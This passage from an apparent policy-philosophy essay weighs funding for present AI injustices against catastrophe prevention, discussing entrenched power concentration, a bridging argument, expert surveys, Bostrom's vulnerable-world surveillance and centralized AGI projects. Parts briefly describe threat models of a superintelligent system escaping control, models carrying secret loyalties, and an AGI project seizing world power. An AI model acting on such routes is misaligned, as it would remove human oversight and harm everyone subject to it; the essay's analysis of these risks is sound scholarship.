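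Members of a small ruling group may also turn against each other. Suppose twenty people share control of the world's AI. Each knows that the other nineteen could combine against her, and a machine that obeys all twenty needs a rule for settling their disagreements. Anyone who can change that rule could stage a coup. The group could prevent this by giving one person complete control, but the other nineteen would then depend on his goodwill, so they have good reason to resist beforehand. Judging by Svolik's figures, this stage appears dangerous for rulers, and automation removes the officers and officials but not the rivals at the top.

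The calculation with three copies assumed that the copies fail independently. If they all run on the same software, one flaw can corrupt them together, and adding more copies doesn't help. A regime that used a single AI system for its army, courts and power stations would be especially vulnerable to such a flaw. It could reduce the danger by using several different systems, but those might come to disagree, or serve different members of the ruling group.

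Finally, a regime could face outside shocks, such as an asteroid, a huge volcanic eruption or a new disease, but advanced technology would protect it against many of these. Bostrom thinks that a technologically mature civilization would face little risk of ruin once it had spread beyond Earth, and that the main remaining danger might be hostile alien intelligence. His reasoning concerns a civilization with a good start, but much of it would also apply to a bad regime.

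*Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes a broader case for optimism. It argues that people who worry about the far future make too little use of economics, political science and law, and that these fields tend to make bad futures look less likely. For example, people who trade and bargain with one another have reasons to keep power divided. But it also says that liberal institutions may need radical changes to govern a world with AI, so it offers little reassurance if those changes aren't made.

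All this makes literal permanence unlikely, but the third premise does not require it. Ord's test is what people could do after the regime ended. If it fell because its rulers relented, people could probably rebuild free institutions. If it fell because the one system that grew the food and ran the hospitals had failed, and nobody alive knew how to do these things without it, its end might be worse than its continuation. A regime that ended after 400 years would have ruled about sixteen generations, none of whom could have removed it. That might count as only a dark age by Ord's definition, but a funder would still have strong reasons to prevent it.

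### A measure that counts only deaths

A case for treating entrenched rule as a catastrophe could also appeal to catastrophe aversion, but there is a problem with how people usually define it. The usual measure of a disaster is the number of deaths. A simple way to give large disasters extra weight is to raise the number of deaths, *D*, to a power slightly greater than one:

disvalue = *D*^1.2

A disaster that kills 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million both have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. The certain disaster has a disvalue of 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000. The unlikely one has an expected disvalue of 0.001 × 1,000,000^1.2, or about 16,000, so it counts about four times as much. If the 1,000 certain deaths happened in 1,000 separate accidents, they would count as only 1,000, and the unlikely disaster would count about sixteen times as much.

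If a small group seized the whole world without killing anyone, *D* would be zero, and so would the disvalue, however long the group ruled. Raising the exponent would change nothing, because zero to any positive power is zero. Catastrophe aversion can cover entrenched rule only if *D* is replaced with a broader measure of loss, *L*, that also counts losses short of death.

Suppose each of eight billion people loses something worth 1% of a life. Then *L* is 80 million, and the seizure counts as much as a war that kills 80 million people at once. If the loss is 10%, *L* is ten times larger and the disvalue about sixteen times larger. The result depends heavily on a percentage that nobody has measured, and the exponent magnifies any error in it. It also depends on whether *L* measures lost welfare, freedom or options.

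| Case | Deaths | Lost welfare | Lost freedom | Lost options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generous ruler takes over the world peacefully and forever | None | None, or a gain | Very large | Very large |
| A harsh world regime kills nobody and falls after ten years | None | Large | Large | Small |
| An epidemic kills a million people | One million | Large | Small | Small |

If *L* refers to welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them, it includes the misery and fear that a body count omits. But the generous ruler causes no loss of welfare if people are better off than they would otherwise have been. Catastrophe aversion gives extra weight only to losses, so it does not apply in his case.

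If *L* refers to freedom, the generous ruler's takeover counts as an enormous loss. But a very large loss is then already under way, since Nord and colleagues' figure of 74% means that about six billion people live in autocracies. Catastrophe aversion still makes a single world ruler worse. With an exponent of 1.2, one regime ruling six billion people is about 2.5 times as bad as 92 equal-sized autocracies that together rule the same number. Some extra weight is reasonable, since nobody can flee from a world government, but 2.5 is a modest multiplier. On this measure, most of what makes entrenched world rule so bad is present in existing autocracies.

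If *L* refers to lost options, it covers everything people could otherwise have chosen or achieved. This measure is closest to Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, and it is the only one that sharply separates the permanent regime from the one that falls after ten years. It also counts the loss in an automated economy that nobody steers, because it doesn't matter who closed the options off. Its main weakness is that it requires comparing the regime with a future that never happened. The losses it measures can also be so large that nothing else seems to matter. Bostrom argues that even a tiny reduction in existential risk may be worth more than saving a billion lives. Anyone who accepts that will rarely fund the disability benefit audits, and the justice side objected to that conclusion from the start.

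### A rich future without self-government

The generous ruler is a hard case for the claim that entrenched rule is a catastrophe, because his subjects may be better off than anyone alive today. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons why a future with extremely concentrated power might turn out all right, though it doesn't find them very convincing. AI could create so much wealth that the powerful could make everyone rich at little cost to themselves. Rulers certain of keeping power would have less reason to censor or torture. And those in charge might have taken power reluctantly, to prevent something worse.

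Caplan's chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, gives a reason to doubt the second of these. It argues that the totalitarian governments of the last century needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to try to turn ordinary people, with their own selfish concerns, into willing servants of the state. A secure ruler could give up the brutality that protected him, but he would be freer to pursue such a project.

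Even for people who care only about welfare, the prospect of entrenched rule can be very bad, because the ruler may be cruel rather than generous. Suppose, on an invented scale, that an open future is worth 5, a generous ruler's world 8 and a cruel ruler's world −10. If the chance of cruelty is *p*, the expected value of entrenched rule is 8 − 18*p*, which is less than 5 whenever *p* is more than one in six. The people most willing to seize power are probably not a random sample of humanity, and 80,000 Hours adds that a ruler who starts out well has no incentive to stay that way once other people's interests become inconvenient. The Khmer Rouge, whose power was unchecked, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians in under four years.

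If the ruler is generous and will remain so, whether his rule is a catastrophe depends on whose welfare counts. Someone who considers only how well the people alive at any time are doing may have no complaint. Someone who also wants there to be many more good lives in the future, as Bostrom's simplest model assumes, will care what the ruler does with the resources beyond Earth. If he keeps eight billion people happy on one planet and leaves everything else unused, he has given up almost all the value humanity could have created, and his rule counts as a flawed realization. It doesn't if he fills other worlds with happy people. On either view, it doesn't matter in itself that nobody can vote.

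Losing self-government to an entrenched ruler matters a great deal on views that value self-government for its own sake. Pettit would say that the ruler dominates his subjects however well he treats them. This grave injustice would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's or Ord's sense only if self-government makes up so much of what is valuable that a future without it achieves just a small part of what was possible. Someone who regards self-government as one good among several, along with health, knowledge and friendship, could condemn the ruler's world as deeply unjust and still say that it keeps most of humanity's potential.

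Bostrom draws a middle position from the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought of the future of humanity as a vast project that people share, including the search for knowledge, the development of many cultural traditions and the hope for a more just society. On this view, how people reach a good outcome matters as well as how good it is. Under the generous ruler, people could keep their science and art, but they could no longer work out together what a more just society would be. That would be a serious loss even if the ruler's answer were good.

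Entrenched rule is also worrying on views that value moral diversity. 80,000 Hours argues that a narrower group of rulers would carry a narrower range of values into the future, and asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. The Romans would have kept slavery and thought it natural. A ruler today presumably has moral blind spots too, and cannot identify them.

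This objection should also worry people who care only about welfare, because they could be wrong about what welfare is or whose welfare counts. Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, he says, humanity would still face an existential risk, because people might choose a future that seemed best at the time but was in fact dismal. He concludes that when people are deeply uncertain about their ultimate aims, the ability to recognize mistakes and change course is very valuable. A ruler with obedient superintelligent AI would be in a similar position to humanity with the genie, but would make the wish alone.

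80,000 Hours concedes that concentrated power could in principle lead to more moral reflection, if those in charge cared about finding out what was right. But a ruler who wanted to discover his own mistakes would need people who could safely disagree with him and act on their disagreement when he refused to listen. That would give him a reason to make himself removable, and if he did, his rule would no longer be entrenched.

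## Whether a shared danger ends the dispute over priorities

Even if entrenched control by a small group is possible, gravely unjust and catastrophic, a foundation with one grant left still has to choose what to fund. A project against entrenched control would be a serious candidate, but it would compete with benefit audits and disaster research for the same money. If the foundation funded it, benefit claimants would still go without their audit.

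People who think the shared danger ends the dispute therefore tend to claim that the harms on both lists have the same cause, not just that both sides have reason to fear the danger.

### Corporate power as a common cause

The common-cause argument begins with the observation that a few companies choose to build dangerous AI, and decide how fast to go and what to release, without the consent of the people who would bear the consequences. Some critics regard current systems as "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding them, while other people expect superintelligence soon. Supporters of the argument think this disagreement matters little politically. If the critics are right, the companies are using the promise of superintelligence to sell flawed products and excuse the damage. If the others are right, the companies are risking everyone's lives. Either way, the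 same companies have too much power and answer to nobody, and the remedies are similar: slow their research, make them liable for harm and enforce competition law against them.

If this is correct, it supports the strong conclusion that the foundation no longer has to choose between justice and catastrophe prevention. Earlier attempts at reconciliation involved asking each side to take an interest in the other's problems. According to the common-cause argument, both sides have been working on the same problem all along, and they can agree on what to do even if they disagree about which of its effects is worst.

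*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, offers some support for the claim that AI companies are the source of these risks. The experts rated how responsible different groups are for addressing 24 risks. For nearly every risk, developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 out of 5, while the people most vulnerable to the risks, users and the affected public, scored much lower. So for a wide range of harms, those who could prevent the harm are mostly not those who would suffer it. But the study's definition of responsibility combined causing a harm with having the skills and the duty to prevent it, so a high score doesn't show that a group causes the harm. Governments and regulators also scored as high as the companies, which fits badly with the claim.

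Some harms would remain even if every AI company answered to the public, including those caused by biased software in small public systems. The program that wrongly refuses disability claims may be a simple scoring tool that a local contractor or the agency's own staff wrote. The claimants are subject to the agency's unaccountable power, not an AI company's. Supporters of the shared-danger argument could widen it to cover all unaccountable power, including that of public bodies. It would then explain this case, but the remedies would no longer be the same, because a claimant needs a tribunal that can overrule the agency, and slowing research on the largest models will not provide one.

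Misuse by individuals would also remain and could get worse. Someone who uses a freely available model to write malware or design a pathogen benefits when powerful AI is spread widely rather than concentrated in a few hands.

Accidents are a mixed case. Suppose a publicly owned laboratory under close parliamentary supervision builds a superintelligent system whose aims turn out to differ from those its builders intended. The supervisors may have insisted on more testing, which would have lowered the risk, but accountability does not give engineers the technical means to control what they build. Companies also take risks partly because they have too little power to restrain one another. A developer that slows down loses ground to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of its caution.

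Unaccountable corporate power therefore contributes to many harms on both lists, but most of those harms also have other causes, and some harms on the lists aren't caused by it at all. The two sides have good reason to campaign against it together. Their other disagreements still matter, because a foundation that spent everything on that campaign would neglect problems that would remain even if the campaign succeeded.

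### From today's concentration to the extreme kind

The common-cause argument also assumes that acting against powerful companies now would help prevent entrenched control later. This is true if today's concentration of power leads to the extreme kind, but if the two are only similar, the same work could reduce an injustice without making the catastrophe any less likely.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically a superintelligent system escaping control. The accumulative route is a build-up of smaller disruptions, none of them existential, that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing on AI and existential risk has concerned the decisive route. Kasirzadeh argues that this has encouraged people to treat social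 and existential risks as separate, when some social risks may be early stages of an existential one.

She illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments facing crises at home cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

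One objection is that many civilizations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so failures spread everywhere, as the disruption from COVID-19 did. That makes a global collapse more plausible, but a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if nobody could rebuild afterwards, and interconnection doesn't show that. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more cautious argument that present harms from AI could make other existential risks worse, even if they don't cause a catastrophe themselves.

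Neither account shows that present concentration leads to entrenched control. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with institutions breaking down, whereas an entrenched regime has effective institutions. Her scenario has extreme inequality in the background, but nobody takes over. Her idea can still be adapted, because the checks that would stop a power grab could also weaken gradually.

Suppose that four checks stand in the way of someone who tries to seize power: courts, the press, public protest and officials who might refuse orders. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that each has an independent 50% chance of stopping the attempt. The attempt then succeeds only if all four fail:

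0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

If years of surveillance, lobbying and dependence on a few companies lower each check's chance of working from 50% to 40%, the attempt's chance of success rises from 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% to 0.6⁴ ≈ 13%. If they lower it to 30%, the attempt succeeds 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the time. Each change looks modest, but together they make success almost four times as likely as it was at 50%. In practice the checks depend on one another, since protesters need to know what has happened and a judge's ruling achieves little if officials ignore it.

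The example also shows why some work on present injustice would do more against entrenchment than other work. Restrictions on police use of facial recognition could plausibly protect the ability to protest. Audits of benefit software would probably do very little to support any of the four checks, even though the claimants' situation resembles life under an entrenched ruler. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications.

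Breaking up a dominant company would also have a limited effect, since a head of government could still give orders to several smaller ones. Present concentration probably raises the risk of extreme concentration, mostly because the leading companies are accumulating money, computing power and political influence. But nobody has measured by how much, and the similarity between the two kinds of concentration is not evidence of the effect's size.

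### Three projects and one grant

The fourth premise of the bridging argument is that if a danger is grave on both counts, it is a priority for both sides. The table below gives invented scores for what one grant from the foundation would achieve on each of three projects. Alignment research represents research on worldwide disasters.

| Project | Gain for justice | Gain for catastrophe prevention | Total |
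|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audits | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Alignment research | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Limits on concentrated power | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Someone who cares only about justice will choose the audits, and someone who cares only about preventing catastrophes will choose alignment research. Each will rank limits on concentrated power second, and only someone who cares about both goals would put those limits first.

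How much that person must care about each can be worked out. Let *w* be the weight on justice, between 0 and 1, so that the weight on catastrophe prevention is 1 − *w*. The scores are then:

- Bias audits: 9*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 8*w*
- Alignment research: 1*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 8*w*
- Limits on concentrated power: 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6

The limits beat the audits if *w* is below 5/8 and beat the research if *w* is above 3/8. So the limits rank first for anyone who gives justice between 37.5% and 62.5% of the weight, but not for anyone with a strong preference either way.

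The result also depends on the scores. If limits on concentrated power scored 5 on each count instead of 6, they would tie with the other two projects at equal weights and lose to one of them at any other weights. If they scored 4, they would lose at all weights. A problem can be quite high on both lists without being the best use of anyone's money. The bridging argument holds only if work on concentrated power does more than half as well, by both standards, as the specialists' favourite projects.

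Now suppose each side controls one grant. If each funds its own favourite, justice and catastrophe prevention each gain 10. If both fund limits on concentrated power, and the second grant achieves as much as the first, justice and catastrophe prevention each gain 12. But if the safety side funds the limits and the justice side breaks the deal and funds audits, justice gains 15 and catastrophe prevention only 7. The safety side has the same incentive to break the deal. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated.

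So even if everyone accepted the bridging argument, the shared project might still go without funding, because each side could hope the other would pay for it. To get the better result, they would need a way to commit themselves, such as a joint fund to which each side contributes only if the other does. The deal is worth making only while additional money for the shared project still achieves enough. If the second grant achieved half as much as the first, two grants for limits on power would produce 9 for each side, and both would do better to fund their own priorities.

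### What one more grant would change

The scores in the table measure what a grant achieves, not how bad the problem is. People often confuse the two because it seems natural to put the worst problem first. Suppose one disaster would cause 100 units of harm and another would cause 20. If a grant could lower the probability of the worse disaster by one in 100,000 or that of the lesser disaster by one in 10,000, it would prevent 0.001 units of expected harm in the first case and 0.002 in the second, so it would be better spent on the lesser disaster.

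The foundation therefore needs to know how much difference its additional money would make. That depends on how much work others are already funding and on whether anyone knows what would help. Showing that entrenched control is both unjust and catastrophic does not answer either question.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would drop the two lists. They define AI safety as the effort to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems, and argue that people should judge each such effort on its merits instead of first sorting it into "social" or "catastrophic". This seems like good advice for the foundation, and it removes one bad reason for neglecting concentrated power, the belief that it belongs to someone else's field. But the foundation would still have to compare a wrongful refusal with a small change in the probability of a disaster, and the dispute began over that comparison.

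The Delphi study of 272 experts is the best available evidence on how specialists rank these problems. In a Delphi study, experts give their judgements over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds, so they can reconsider. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause by 2030.

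Power centralization ranked fourth among the 24 risks, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. The top three (dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks) each scored 3.49, so the order of the four means very little. On average, the experts gave an 18% chance that power centralization would cause catastrophic harm within five years, with a margin of error from about 12% to 25%. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

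These results support the claim that concentrated power ranks high among the risks of AI, but 18% is not the probability of extreme power concentration. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to, for example, democratic institutions. An expert who expected AI to cause expensive inequality but no entrenched ruler could have given a high figure, especially since the category also includes the unfair distribution of benefits. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, and power centralization was among the risks they disagreed on most, according to the study.

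The study asked the experts to repeat their estimates on the assumption that governments and organizations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization then fell from 18% to 11%, while the chance from competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%. Power centralization fell less even though it started higher, which hints that the experts thought it was harder to reduce. One of them called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because those who develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. This evidence is only suggestive, since the study did not ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk, the margins of error are wide, and each expert may have imagined different policies. Still, it is a reason not to treat a high rank for severity as a recommendation to fund work on that risk.

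### Choosing together without the same reasons

If limits on concentrated power turn out to be a good second choice for both sides, there are two ways to justify choosing them. The first applies to someone who is morally uncertain, meaning that she doesn't know which moral view is correct. A trustee might think it about as likely that the claims of the worst off come first as that preventing the largest disasters does. If she uses those probabilities as the weights in the table, she will choose the limits because they have the highest expected value given her beliefs, not as a compromise to avoid conflict.

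Her calculation needs a common scale, though, which the two moral views don't provide. People who set priorities by the size of the harm may say that a point of catastrophe prevention is worth ten points of justice. Multiplying the catastrophe column by ten gives totals of 19 for the audits, 91 for alignment research and 66 for the limits, so the research comes out well ahead even though the trustee still gives each view a 50% chance. She could instead give each view equal influence on the decision, however large its numbers are. That rule is reasonable, but someone who thinks the stakes are ten times larger will think it ignores them.

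Appealing to moral uncertainty also doesn't help when people are confident. The claimants' advocate may be sure that present wrongs come first, and the alignment researcher may be just as sure that they don't. Incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a measure but not on the reasons for it, are meant for such cases. In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommend them when the underlying disagreement looks intractable, at least in the time available, and a shared practical problem is urgent. They give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one example.

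The dispute over AI priorities plausibly meets both conditions. It has lasted for years with little sign of resolution, and if AI weakens the checks on power, waiting for philosophers to agree could mean acting too late. Stix and Maas also think that policymakers may treat a divided community as competing interest groups and ignore them all. A joint campaign might therefore achieve more than two separate ones, which would raise the limits' scores in the table.

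Their evidence is three historical cases. They suggest that a bitter public debate in 2003 between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley harmed the nanotechnology community's influence on policy. By contrast, biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on standards for research on recombinant DNA. And a group of technical and social scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them. Three cases chosen to illustrate a point can't show that unity causes success, since people may unite behind an effort that was going to succeed anyway. The treaty is the most useful comparison, because those scientists agreed closely on one concrete goal.

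An agreement of this kind can break down when it is carried out. Suppose both sides support a new public body to oversee the largest AI developers, and it starts with ten inspectors. The claimants' advocate wants them to check whether the models discriminate, while the alignment researcher wants them to check whether the models could escape control. The law creating the body doesn't specify which check comes first, because its supporters left their reasons out of it, so the dispute continues within the body. The agreement may still be worthwhile if the body limits the companies' power whichever inspection comes first. But it supports only the weak conclusion that the two sides share one priority.

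### Distraction and co-option

People who work on present injustice may suspect that such a deal would serve the other side. They could fear that talk of catastrophe will draw attention away from the claimants, or that people who care mainly about catastrophe will use the language of justice to win support for what they already wanted.

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* called for people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. People can care about both, but that doesn't help a foundation decide where to spend a grant, since it can spend the money only once.

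In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms or benefits. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these were and how much they would matter.

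The items about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points, though this effect was weaker in the third. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats thought that immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. All groups rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

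Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, on which hearing about extinction makes the public care less about bias. But their participants read five short items once, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, and weaker still about people who allocate money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Distraction in institutions would also be harder to prove. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, the release of ChatGPT could explain both the surge of investment in AI and the growth of concern about existential risk, so their rising together doesn't show that one caused the other.

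A complaint from the global South concerns whose suffering counts, and better polling wouldn't answer it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich countries that treat existential risk as the most important danger overlook people who are already suffering. It cites Kenya, where misinformation campaigns did damage before large language models existed. It objects only to ranking existential risk first. It also argues that the usual list of immediate harms fails to capture what AI could do to poorer countries. So a coalition of ethics and safety researchers in California and London could agree on a priority and still leave out most of the people whom concentrated power would affect.

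Co-option is harder to measure than distraction, but there are signs to look for. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as invoking the other community's concerns for rhetorical cover without changing one's own methods or priorities. If a safety organization starts describing its work as defending the powerless, one can ask whether its budget has changed, whether people like the claimants have a say in its decisions, and whether it would support a measure that helped them but did nothing about catastrophe. Co-option can also happen in the other direction. Someone who wants stricter competition law for ordinary reasons might start calling every large merger a threat to humanity's future because grants are available for work on such threats.

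The shared project is especially open to this charge because it can replace work on present harms while appearing to include it. A foundation that moves its money from benefit audits to limits on concentrated power can correctly say, by the scores in the table, that it still funds justice. But the audits would help particular claimants next year, while the limits would mostly benefit people who might otherwise live under an entrenched ruler.

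### How far the two fields already meet

If concentrated power were already bringing AI ethics and AI safety together, research in the two fields would probably show it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers. They used a language model to score each paper on how seriously it engages with the other field and how far it combines the concerns of both. Of the papers whose full text was available, 95.4% fell into a category they call disengagement. Another 72 papers place the two sets of concerns side by side without examining the tensions between them, and 32 mostly attack the other side. Only 59 are "critically bridging", meaning they address the disagreements directly and also look for common ground.

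The 95.4% figure is weak evidence of hostility, because a paper on how a program handles unusual data has no particular reason to discuss racial discrimination, and vice versa. The classification is also approximate. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the papers, their initial agreement on the scores was modest. It improved after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the final agreement is not a fully independent check. Still, the classification error would have to be very large for bridging to be common.

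Papers that engage with the other field mostly discuss whose values AI systems should follow and how to govern the systems, and seldom discuss technical work such as making them robust to attack. Only about one in seven of these papers discuss competition between developers, but those that do largely agree that it undermines safety. Concentrated power comes up mainly in the debate over whether developers should publish their models, where people who fear misuse disagree with people who fear control by a few companies. That debate also covers whether safety measures themselves could concentrate power. So the two fields also have reason to disagree about concentrated power, the proposed common ground in the bridging argument.

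Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bridging problems, communities and worldviews. They found shared problems, such as how to tell whether a test of an AI system measures what it claims to. They did not study whether the communities could merge or the worldviews converge, and they doubt that either would necessarily be desirable, since separate groups may notice different things. Roytburg and Miller's data suggest that the links between the communities depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join safety researchers to ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still about 53%, so most of this dependence comes from the way academic networks are built.

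Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also raise, but leave open, the question of whether researchers could place algorithmic bias and the loss of human control on a single continuum of unequal power instead of treating them as competing priorities. A shared continuum would help researchers see how one problem might grow into another, but a funder would still have to choose which problems on it to fund. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately set aside cases in which the two fields' goals are mutually exclusive or one side's gain is the other's loss. The foundation's last grant is such a case, unless the two sides can first agree to pool their money.

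## When safety measures concentrate power

Some ways of preventing other disasters would put more power in fewer hands. 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, yet it concedes that concentrating power could reduce three other risks from AI. An AI takeover might become less likely, because a sole developer would face no competitive pressure to skimp on safety. War between great powers would no longer be a danger if one country held all the power. And if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, nobody else could use them to make a biological weapon.

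A person who cares only about preventing extinction might therefore support the kind of control that a person concerned with justice most wants to prevent. This is the hardest case for the bridging argument, because concentrated power would then divide the two sides.

### The vulnerable world

The best-known argument for accepting such control comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

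Nuclear weapons turned out to be what Bostrom calls a grey ball, a technology that is harmful but does not destroy civilization, because making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and civilization would not survive if each of them destroyed a city.

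He hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no global authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few wanting destruction.

Bostrom argues that stopping all technological progress is hardly realistic, and he thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would achieve little, because halving the number of would-be destroyers would still leave more than 4,000. The remaining options are much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious activity, and officers can send a drone or a police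 unit. At $140 per person a year, he calculates, states could watch the whole world for less than 1% of its output. They might have to build the system before anyone makes a dangerous discovery, since the discovery could be used within days.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that a system of this kind would be good overall. He warns that such a system would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. To reduce the danger, he suggests designing the system so that it works only when several independent parties agree. But his argument requires only that somebody be able to prevent devastation, and he notes that a single dominant superpower could in theory do so.

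Bostrom's argument has a gap for anyone who cares mainly about permanent losses. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. People could eventually recover from either, but might never recover from a world government that nobody could remove.

The trade-off is closer if the black ball would cause extinction. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that worldwide surveillance would lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 2% but raise the chance of permanent tyranny by *q* percentage points. Let *s* be how bad the tyranny would be as a fraction of how bad extinction would be. The surveillance does more good than harm only if:

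*q* × *s* < 8

If only extinction matters, *s* is zero, and the surveillance is worth having however much it raises the risk of tyranny. The surveillance stops being worthwhile once *q* passes 16 points if tyranny is half as bad as extinction, or 8 points if it is equally bad. Someone who agrees with Pettit would also ask who controls the officers. If the officers could watch and stop anyone at will, they would already dominate everyone, even if no tyrant ever took over.

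### A single AI project

Proposals to let only one project build the most advanced AI rest on similar reasoning. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes an international institution with a monopoly on advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computation, make cloud-computing companies enforce the ban, and restrict the supply of AI chips. MAGIC would work in an isolated, heavily guarded facility. It would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and move to stronger models only if it succeeded. With no competitors, it could stop and wait without falling behind.

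*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that supports the plan, claims that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of powerful AI. That is doubtful, because Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security may require limiting the most advanced research to a few people. Most member states would then have to trust what those few told them. Hausenloy and colleagues also accept that centralization could slow safety research, and they do not address whether a worldwide ban is politically feasible.

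One country could also centralize AI development on its own. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should do this, but proposes safeguards in case it does. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and workers could raise safety concerns anonymously through someone else.

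It is unclear whether these safeguards would still work once the project had more power than the people meant to restrain it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises this problem when comparing one project with several. If there were several, each would have the expertise to notice a secret loyalty in another's models and a motive to report it. Each would also have to sell good AI to the public to keep up with the others. A single project could let outside companies adapt and sell its models, but its leaders could later reverse that policy. It would also probably work more closely with the government than each of several projects would, which would remove another independent centre of power.

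Centralization also gives anyone who wants to seize power more to gain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first AGI project might become a world government without anyone planning it. If AI improved itself fast enough, the project could develop superintelligence before other countries could respond, then disarm their militaries or stop them from building superintelligence themselves. Whoever controlled the project would hold that power. A project meant to end a race between companies could therefore start a more dangerous race between countries, because those that saw this coming might steal the project's models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack it.

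Forethought's 2024 comparison tentatively concludes that centralizing Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it describes the overall effect as very unclear. Pooling American computing power could give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful, or it could prompt China to pool its own. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, grants that high safety standards may be harder to maintain with many developers. But 80,000 Hours points out that regulation, international agreements and better technical methods could reduce the same risks, so a single project is not the only alternative to an unrestrained race.

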